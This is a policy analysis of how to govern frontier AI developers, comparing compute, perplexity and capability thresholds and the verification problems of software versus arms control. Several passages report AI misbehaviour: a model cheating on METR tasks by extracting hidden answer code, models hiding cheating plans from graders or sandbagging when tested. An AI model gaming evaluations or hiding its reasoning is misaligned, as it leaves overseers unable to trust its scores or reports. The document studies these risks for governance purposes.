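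Even the exemption for security, alignment and safety work has a technical condition. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that staff may use the model for this work only after the company has cleared it for internal use. That clearance depends on tests, which have to improve as the models do.

### Compute thresholds in law

Most existing rules for frontier AI use training compute as their trigger. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, which include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, which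 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs.

The California report describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a dangerous ability can be detected only once there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds on these grounds, as an objective but indirect measure of risk that allows officials to act early.

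But training methods improve. If they become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows this for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
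| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The rates in the first and last rows are the ends of the range in *The Closing Window* (2026), which draws on estimates by Ho, Scher and others. Efficiency is hard to measure because researchers have to find equally capable models built in different ways, then compare how much compute each took to train. If efficiency tripled every year, legislators could set a compute limit and revisit it two years later, but if it grew 60-fold, the limit might be obsolete before the law took effect. If the trend continued long enough, a dangerous model might need only a single consumer graphics chip, and *The Closing Window* concedes that governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

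Other people complain that the thresholds are too low. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a political blog, includes the objection that Anthropic has circulated sample legislation in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when today's frontier models take about 10²⁷. The post gives no source for the larger figure, but if it is right, the proposed threshold is 1% of what frontier models take and could cover many models that nobody would now call frontier models.

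Both complaints can be right because they concern different things. The compute needed for a given danger falls as methods improve, while the compute used to train the leading models has risen as companies spend more. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models therefore has to fall over time, while one meant to catch only the leading companies has to rise, so no fixed number can serve both purposes for long. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 tried to separate the two purposes. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would bind a developer only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial test would exempt most small companies, including any that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

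Developers can also add capability in ways that a training threshold does not register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three:

- A developer can spend more compute when running the model, for example by having it reason at length or produce many answers and keep the best.
- It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, and get similar abilities for much less compute.
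- It can fine-tune an existing model, adjusting it with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a finished model. The paper cites defenders of thresholds who accept that regulators need to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. Used that way, compute works fairly well for the modest purpose of choosing which models officials should examine, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models are safe.

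### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different number. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing important mathematical results. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct fragment rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last of these models.

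Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI. He set no figure or date for that limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

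Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that the score improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if the compute stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the current acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

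But perplexity is, if anything, more closely tied to the present technology, because it measures only pretraining. Pachocki himself notes that written reasoning greatly increased what models could do without improving their scores. thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit agreed in 2023 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress over that period. No one knows the lowest possible score, either. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that looked cautious at first could become lax.

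Scores are also difficult to compare between companies, because developers split text into different fragments and use different test texts. OpenAI's main test uses its own internal code. Microsoft could publish a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it splits text the same way as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the same test. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might switch to a measure that does not depend on how text is split and find other test texts. That would make scores easier to compare, but they would still not reflect anything done after pretraining.

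### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold is defined by the dangerous capability itself. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes its basic form as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays the model if necessary until they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in every company policy it studied in 2024. Typical ones concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research.

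OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't mention compute, weights or any training method, so it would also apply to a model built on principles not yet discovered. But what counts as "well-defended" changes each year. Defenders now use AI to find and repair flaws, so a model that could break into most well-defended systems in January might fail against the repaired ones in December. This change in the standard is reasonable, since the danger would have fallen too, but testers have to keep replacing their targets.

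Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is "sustained 2x acceleration", meaning that AI has doubled the pace of progress and the effect has lasted. The threshold doesn't name any technique, but it needs a unit of progress and a fixed period for comparison. Without a fixed period, the doubled pace would become the normal one after a year or two, and the threshold would rise with it. Tech Trenches gives METR's estimate for Anthropic as about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained also delays the trigger. If a company needs six months of evidence before it declares that progress has doubled, it will already have made a year's progress at the old rate.

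These definitions could last for many years, but the tests for whether a model meets them will not. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, writes that durable benchmarks have become hard to create because AI systems match people on new tests much sooner than the designers expect. Most tests are also far easier than causing the catastrophe they are meant to warn about. When a model fails an easy test, people can be fairly confident that it could not cause the catastrophe, but when it passes, they learn very little about whether it could.

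Karnofsky's remedy is what he calls a limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological or chemical weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but it would stay useful for about as long as the threshold itself, and developers could judge their cheaper tests against it. (Scores on any of these tests also vary with the tools and time that testers give the model.)

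A company can avoid outdated thresholds by not setting any. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies more on published arguments that its models are safe. Karnofsky thinks it preserves the policy's original goals. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and is also the judge of whether it has. He accepts that nobody knows yet where all the red lines should be, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any. A duty to make a convincing argument will never become outdated as the technology changes, but competitors cannot tell when a company has broken it.

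### Rules about written reasoning

Some norms depend on a feature that current models happen to have. Before answering a difficult question, many models write out their reasoning, which developers call a chain of thought. Staff or another AI model can monitor this reasoning for signs of intent to cheat or deceive. If the automated graders that score a model's attempts during training also saw the reasoning and marked down plans to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore does not show the written reasoning to automated graders.

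This rule of conduct is unusually precise. The settings of a training run show what each grader received, so an evaluator would not need to judge how capable the model was or what the staff intended. The rule could also apply to every developer in the same way.

However, the practice is useful only while the written reasoning shows what the model is doing. A future model might do most of its reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read, or write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. The developer could then follow the rule perfectly and get no protection from it, and the compliance reports could still all be in order. An obsolete compute threshold is easier to notice, because capable models appear below it.

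OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says developers might have to achieve, for example, "a successor to CoT monitors" (chain-of-thought monitors) before they go beyond the first perplexity limit. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

Developers could agree to a broader rule that they won't train a model against whatever monitor they rely on to catch its misbehaviour. This rule would still apply if models' reasoning stopped being readable, but somebody would have to identify the monitor each time and check that it still worked. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. According to Mathur, it assesses the effects of significant new algorithms on safety and monitoring before using them in training.

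### Norms with almost no technical trigger

Some conduct norms, such as a rule against retaliation, can depend very little on the technology. Such a rule forbids a company to dismiss, demote or sue an employee who reports a danger. The report triggers the rule, and a labour court would not need to know how the model worked to decide whether the company had punished the employee for it.

Even this rule assumes that employees can notice the danger. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems do much more of the work, a serious breach might happen without any human seeing it. The rule would still be clear and enforceable, but fewer of the people it protects would know about a breach.

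Incident reporting rules need a definition of a serious incident, and legislators can base it on harm. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have let officials ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. These thresholds would apply in nearly the same way to any kind of AI. A reporting rule could use much lower thresholds and apply them to harm that has already happened, so nobody would have to predict anything. It would also have to cover near misses, such as a model that gains access to an outside system but does no damage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents.

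A record-keeping rule needs some technical detail because it must specify what to record. It might require a company to list every training run and checkpoint, and to log which jobs used which model and when. The company would record them all and leave others to decide later which models are dangerous and which jobs count as capability research, so good records can make up for some of the vagueness in other norms. If an agency defines capability research more clearly next year, it can apply the new definition to last year's logs.

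A norm that hardly depends on the technology may still achieve little. For example, a developer can publish a risk report every six months whatever kind of model it has, but thezvi doubts that anyone could write such a requirement in a way that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it uses in practice.

### Ranking the norms

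The table ranks the main candidate norms from least to most dependent on the technology. The ranking assumes that the law or agreement names the companies it binds or identifies them by revenue.

| Norm | What someone must measure or judge | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation against staff | Whether the company punished someone for speaking up | AI systems doing work that no employee sees |
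| Keeping records | Whether the records are complete | New kinds of training or use that the list leaves out |
| Reporting incidents | How much harm occurred, or nearly occurred | New kinds of accident that nobody recognises as one |
| Staged release | Whether each stage went well enough to continue | Safety tests that models have outgrown |
| Waiting period | Whether a model advances the frontier, and which work is capability research | Models that never finish training, or new research methods |
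| Pausing at a capability threshold | Whether a model is dangerous, and later whether it is safe | Tests too easy to show either |
| Keeping reasoning from graders | What the graders receive, and whether the reasoning is still informative | Models whose real reasoning nobody can read |

Some of these rankings are debatable. The waiting period ranks above pausing because it ends on a set date, while a pause ends only when someone makes a second technical judgement that the model is safe. Keeping reasoning from graders ranks last because one change in how models reason could make it pointless, though it is easy to check at present and might rank higher if ease of checking were the standard.

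The claim that conduct norms outlast technical limits is therefore true of the norms at the top of the table, but these mostly help people find out what has happened. The norms that would slow a dangerous development all need a technical threshold, which will become outdated at about the same rate whether the rule restricts conduct or capability.

### Thresholds that a named body can revise

One response is to write the duty into law and let a named body keep the threshold up to date. The law could require a developer to wait 60 days before using a significantly more capable model for capability research, and the body would publish the tests and the scores that count as significant. Amodei's November proposal takes this approach, with a qualified agency setting capability thresholds and the safety requirements for each. Hot Air reports that he named the AI safety body at the US National Institute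 of Standards and Technology. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want officials to define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks, although they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing it would outweigh the drawbacks.

How often the body should revise a threshold depends on how fast the threshold becomes outdated. Anthropic's June framework proposed reviewing thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability instead of compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, a compute threshold will be wrong by at most a factor of 3 at each yearly review. If efficiency improves by a factor of 60 each year, the threshold could be wrong by a factor of 60, and the body would have to revise it every three months to keep the error below a factor of 3. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*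 recommends that regulators have the power to revise thresholds quickly and that they use capability tests to set the compute figure.

Officials may not be able to set these limits well. Hyperdimensional argued in early 2026 against adopting technical standards for frontier developers at that time, mainly out of doubt that policymakers could design them. This is a stronger argument against fixing a number in a statute, where a mistake may last for years, than against giving a specialist body a number it can correct. But such a body can also make mistakes, fall behind the technology, or give in to pressure from the companies it regulates.

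Companies already revise their own thresholds, as Anthropic did with the ASL-4 promise that Obsolete reported on. An outside body could announce each revision with its reasons and apply it to every developer on the same date. To let companies plan, it could allow a training run to finish under the threshold in force when the run began. The law could also lower a compute threshold automatically by a set factor each year unless the body decided otherwise, so that the rule would not become outdated if the body was short of staff or under pressure to do nothing.

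## How software capabilities differ from physical ones

A body that could revise thresholds would still have to find out what each company has built and how the company is using it. Arms inspectors have decades of experience with missiles and nuclear plants, but little of it carries over directly to a file of model weights. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the harm an AI system might do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal calculations to work out what its parts do, but they can't yet produce evidence that most experts would accept as conclusive.

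### Copies that cost almost nothing

A country building a second missile needs much the same materials and labour as it needed for the first, whereas a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

Counting, the simplest method in arms control, achieves little with AI models, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand more. SALT I could freeze the number of missile launchers because each side could count the other's silos from space. Destruction of a model is just as hard to confirm. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could confirm that the other side was eliminating its missiles, but a company that deletes a model in front of an inspector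 proves only that one copy is gone. The Sanders-Casar bill, which calls for the destruction of any superintelligence, would face this problem.

Copies also weaken conduct norms. During a waiting period, an inspector might watch the new model do nothing but safety work for 14 days while a second copy, on machines the company had not mentioned, helped design the next model. The logs the inspector saw could all be accurate. Moving a copy to other machines leaves some evidence in the company's network records, but the company keeps those records and could alter them. If an outsider stole a copy, even an honest company might not know there was anything to report.

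### Changes after the inspector leaves

An inspector who counts a country's missiles can be fairly sure that the number won't double within a month. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that where the difference between a permitted and a banned capability lies in software, a country could update the software after the inspectors leave. An AI company can swap checkpoints, rewrite a model's instructions or connect the model to new tools within minutes. Fine-tuning takes longer, but it needs far less compute than training, so machines that trained a model in 100 days can typically fine-tune it in less than a day.

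Lamberth and Scharre describe two possible remedies. Engineers could build the permitted program into hardware that nobody can rewrite, or install devices that monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. The first might suit a weapon that runs the same program for years, but it would be useless for a developer that keeps changing its models. Continuous monitoring fits better, although Lamberth and Scharre worry that an innocent update just before a conflict could look like a violation. AI companies make innocent updates all the time, so an inspector would learn very little from an alert without an explanation of what had changed and why.

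A yearly audit of software describes the company only as it was on the day of the audit. This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators over the visiting auditor that the White House accord would allow.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

When inspectors catch a country enriching more uranium than it promised, other governments may still have months to respond before it has a bomb, and the country can dilute the uranium or ship it abroad. Governments have no such interval once a developer publishes a model's weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Sastry and others that finds no direct nuclear parallel to the risk from publishing weights.

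In 2023, Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Lamberth and Scharre add that competitors can rebuild models they have not stolen. Open models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, respectively.

A public release of a model is probably the easiest violation to detect, because anyone can download the file, but it is also the hardest to put right. A fine might deter other companies, but it would not recover the copies, and people who downloaded the model could remove its safeguards without having signed any agreement. An inspector therefore has to check the model before it is released. For other breaches, such as a late incident report, checking afterwards may be good enough.

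### Scores that depend on what surrounds the model

A missile's range depends partly on its payload, but an engineer can calculate an upper limit from its size and fuel. No one can calculate a similar limit on what an AI model can do, and its test results vary enormously with the tools and software used with it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for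 the first.

Those two scores came from slightly different reasoning settings, but the gap remained when both harnesses used the maximum setting (62.7% versus 98.6%). In the standard harness, the score fell to 17.5% at a low reasoning setting.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public version of the games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI naturally prefers a harness in which its models do well, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest that the effect is real.

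ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard harness compares different companies' models on equal terms. The tailored harness lets a model use the features its developer designed for it, so its score is closer to what the company can do with the model internally. A verifier would have difficulty choosing between them. If a pause began at a score of 80%, Astra would trigger it in one harness but not in the other.

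Scoring rules can matter even more than harnesses. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

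| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model can do the job honestly, but finding a way round the rules is also an ability, as the Hugging Face attack showed. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others from the general trend and from further test scores that OpenAI supplied. That was reasonable, but a verifier using the same method in a dispute between rivals would be relying partly on figures from the company under inspection.

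Models may also perform below their real ability when someone tests them, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three kinds of improvement that leave the underlying model largely unchanged. Inference gain comes from spending more compute when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, narrow fine-tuning and combinations of agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Once the method for building such a system is known, others can copy it freely. Asset gain comes from resources the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data on pathogens or weapons. Goemans and colleagues cite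 research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. A company's own testers could not have found that improvement without the data.

As a remedy, they suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do. A verifier could apply this fairly by allotting the same budget, staff and number of weeks to each company's model. The finding would be narrower, but another team could repeat the test. For example, a verifier might find that a team with $1 million and six weeks could not get the model to break into a well-defended system.

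These differences create more uncertainty about when a norm applies than about whether a company has done what it requires. For example, test scores aren't needed to determine whether a company used its new model for capability research on the tenth day of a waiting period.

### Missiles, centrifuges, pathogens and cyber weapons

Physical things can pose these problems too, and some are harder to inspect than some digital ones. The table compares a frontier model with four technologies that governments have tried, or might try, to control.

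| Property | Ballistic missile | Uranium centrifuge | Pathogen | Cyber weapon | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making another | Needs a factory | Needs precision parts | Grows from a small sample | Copy the file | Copy the file, then find chips to run it |
| Evidence of having it | Silos and launchers | Buildings, equipment and traces of uranium | Very little outside the laboratory | Very little until someone uses it | Data centres, but not which models they hold |
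| Changing it after inspection | Slow | Fairly quick, but the uranium shows it | Possible in an ordinary laboratory | Minutes | Minutes for tools and prompts, longer for training |
| Undoing its spread | Owners can destroy it | Owners can destroy it, but others may keep the designs | Very hard once it infects people | Copies remain, but repairs can make them useless | Copies remain, and no single repair removes the danger |
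| Judging its power | Fairly easy from size and tests | Fairly easy from the number and type of machines | Depends on strain, delivery and immunity | Depends on the target's defences | Depends on tools, budget and prompts |

A pathogen is a physical object, but on most points of comparison it is closer to a cyber weapon than to a missile. It is tiny, it multiplies, and the equipment used to grow it is also used to make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal system for checking that countries comply.

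The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The useful isotope, uranium-235, usually makes up 3 to 5% of the uranium in power-station fuel, while a weapon needs about 90%. Inspectors can sample the uranium and measure how enriched it is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with a data centre, where no physical trace distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. The chips use electricity and give off heat in both cases.

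A cyber weapon is easier to hide than a frontier model because a single programmer with a laptop can write one, and nobody has trained a leading model that way. But a cyber weapon often loses its value when the target's owner repairs the flaw it exploits, while a general-purpose model could look for another flaw.

Inspectors are more likely to detect a dangerous activity if it needs something large or scarce, or leaves lasting traces they can examine. These factors matter more than whether the technology is physical.

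### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation of why arms control works for some technologies and fails for others. Their first variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. The harder this is, the more an inspector needs to see. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may learn. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found roughly this pattern.

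| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970. Countries could agree on limits without inspections. | Warships. Countries relied mainly on their own intelligence. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. Countries accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology. Countries agreed on almost nothing. |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections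 during the SALT talks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists satellites, overflight photography and seismographs among the methods the two sides used instead.

Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, and it was also unwilling to let Soviet inspectors study satellites that much of its military depended on.

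Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right corner, where both problems are severe. They are writing about governments and military systems, but rules among frontier developers face much the same problems. To verify a waiting period, an inspector has to tell capability research from safety research, and the logs that would help might also reveal the company's methods, its customers' data and its plans for the next model. In the 1990s, similar concerns led American drug companies to lobby against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which they feared would expose their trade secrets.

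For technologies of this kind, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour and watch for its effects, rather than try to limit what others possess. The United States and China did something like this in 2015, when they agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The disadvantage is that governments can respond only after the damage is done. For AI, the suggestion supports rules about incidents such as break-ins, because the victim may notice them. It supports waiting periods much less, because if a company broke one, the visible effect might be a better model a few weeks early, which outsiders could not distinguish from the result of good engineering.

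The history of rockets suggests that a technology that is hard to inspect need not remain so. Developers could do capability research on one set of machines and everything else on another, and keep a new model off the research machines until its waiting period ended. An inspector would then check where the model was running instead of what it was being used for. The company would lose some efficiency, since spare chips in one group could not be used for work in the other, and somebody would still have to check that no model or useful output crossed between them.

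Lamberth and Scharre suggest instead regulating a broader category that people can see. It would be hard to verify that a country's small armed drones were not autonomous, but easier to verify that it had no small armed drones at all. Cold War treaties took this approach by limiting whole classes of missile, whatever warheads they carried. The drawback is that the rule also covers harmless cases. In AI, this approach would mean regulating very large training runs, which are visible.

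### What large training runs leave in view

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The table shows how many of these chips a run of each size would need, and how much electricity they would draw at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Training compute | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
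| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 40 kilowatts |

The first row is the size the Hot Air post gave for today's frontier models. A training run that large needs huge buildings, heavy power lines and cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. The developer must also buy the chips from an industry that a few companies and countries dominate. The hardware for the run in the last row would fit in a small server room.

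Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which on the assumptions above means roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. At that scale, an inspector has to check that the known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues think a combination of methods, such as devices attached to chips and interviews with staff, could eventually give governments confidence on both points, though engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that many agreements are likely to be verifiable, even soon, given enough political will, but that most of the methods will probably need years of research first.

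The physical evidence helps mainly in finding hidden sites. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But Lamberth and Scharre observe that chip controls can work even if a few chips slip through, because a cheat needs a great many to achieve anything. Someone who smuggled 500 chips past the inspectors would need more than 150 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers may weaken this advantage by learning to spread a run over many smaller sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists among the main difficulties.

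A frontier project's many employees are also a source of evidence, because any of them might report a violation or give an inconsistent account of it in an interview.

Smaller models are harder to monitor. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) roughly estimates a model's ability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and the compute used to run it. If the weights were equal, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the compute and compensate by using ten times as much on each answer. The formula is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, and in practice this trade-off works only within limits. But Goemans and colleagues give an example in which a new way of combining repeated attempts brought Qwen3-4B, a model with only about four billion parameters, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Many people own a computer that could run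 a model of that size.

Distillation similarly separates ability from the original training run. A distilled model may run on private hardware that no inspector knows about. Still, someone must first train the large model, and if its developer sells access through accounts, that developer may notice a customer collecting outputs in bulk. Inspectors can therefore use chip counts to identify who is able to advance the frontier, but not everyone who follows a year or two behind. This gap is far more serious for a ban that has to bind everyone than for norms among the leading developers, because those companies are few, well known and dependent on enormous data centres.

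Use after training is the larger gap for conduct norms, because a building full of chips looks the same whether the model is answering customers or designing its successor. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites an estimate that running models takes four times as much compute as training them, and projects that the share for running them will grow, so developers could hide forbidden work among a large amount of ordinary activity. According to *Beyond Training*, engineers have proposed ways to verify how models are used after training and policy researchers have proposed duties to govern that use, but the two groups have largely ignored each other's work.

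A copied model still needs chips to run, and chips, unlike the model, cannot be copied in 13 minutes. AI research also needs compute for experiments, beyond what the model itself uses. A company that broke its waiting period on a large scale would have to divert that compute from its customers or from declared work, and an inspector with a full count of its chips could ask about the unaccounted chip-hours.

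## What would have to be checked, and by what means

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge, to a stated confidence, whether the party has kept a particular rule. An inspector who finds unaccounted-for chip-hours has not yet shown that a company broke a rule, because the machines may have stood idle or an engineer may have forgotten to log a harmless job.

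Most frontier developers already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of the jobs that staff run, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. This doesn't reassure rivals, who can't see the records and wouldn't know whether to believe them if they could. Verification has to start from a specific claim that a developer wants others to accept. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives examples, including claims about a training run, safety tests and their results, how people use a finished model, and how much compute a developer has.

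### True records and complete records

Baker and colleagues begin with declarations, in which a company reports its large computing facilities and what it has used them for. A verifier then has to establish that the declarations are correct, meaning that everything in them is true, and complete, meaning that the company left nothing out. They break the task into four questions:

- Did each declared job happen as the company described it?
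- Did the job comply with the rule?
- Did the company run any large job in its known data centres without declaring it?
- Does the company have large numbers of chips that it has not declared at all?

Suppose a company records that its staff used the new model to test a security patch on the ninth day of a waiting period. If they actually used it to design a training method, the record is false. If they had logged that work honestly, the record would be correct, but the company would still have broken the rule. If they had not logged it at all, the log would be incomplete, even if every record in it were correct.

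A company that wanted to hide a breach would use the method its verifier was least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate the overall chance of catching a breach as roughly the chance of catching it at the verifier's weakest check. A verifier who would detect 99% of false records but only 20% of unlogged jobs should claim closer to 20% confidence in catching a breach.

Completeness is usually the hardest claim to check because it requires showing that something did not happen. A single record can prove that a company tested a model, but not that nobody used the model for research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges in checking AI agreements.

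### What five norms would require

The table lists what a verifier would have to establish for four conduct norms and, for comparison, one capability limit (a cap on the size of a training run).

| Norm | Claim to prove | Evidence | Access | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Nobody used the new model for capability research before the period ended | Logs of every job that ran the model, a list of its copies, and accounts of chip use | Job logs, code, research plans and staff | Research methods and plans for the next model |
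| Testing before internal use | The company finished the agreed tests on this exact model before staff began using it | Dated results, a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, and the record of first use | The model, or a secure facility that can run it | The weights, and the test questions |
| Staged release | Only permitted users had access at each stage, and the company met the conditions for moving to the next | Account records, and test and incident results from each stage | Customer systems and samples of use | Customers' identities and data |
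| Incident reporting | The company reported every serious incident accurately and on time | Security alerts, transcripts of what agents did, internal messages and accounts from victims | Security systems, transcripts and staff | Security weaknesses and customers' data |
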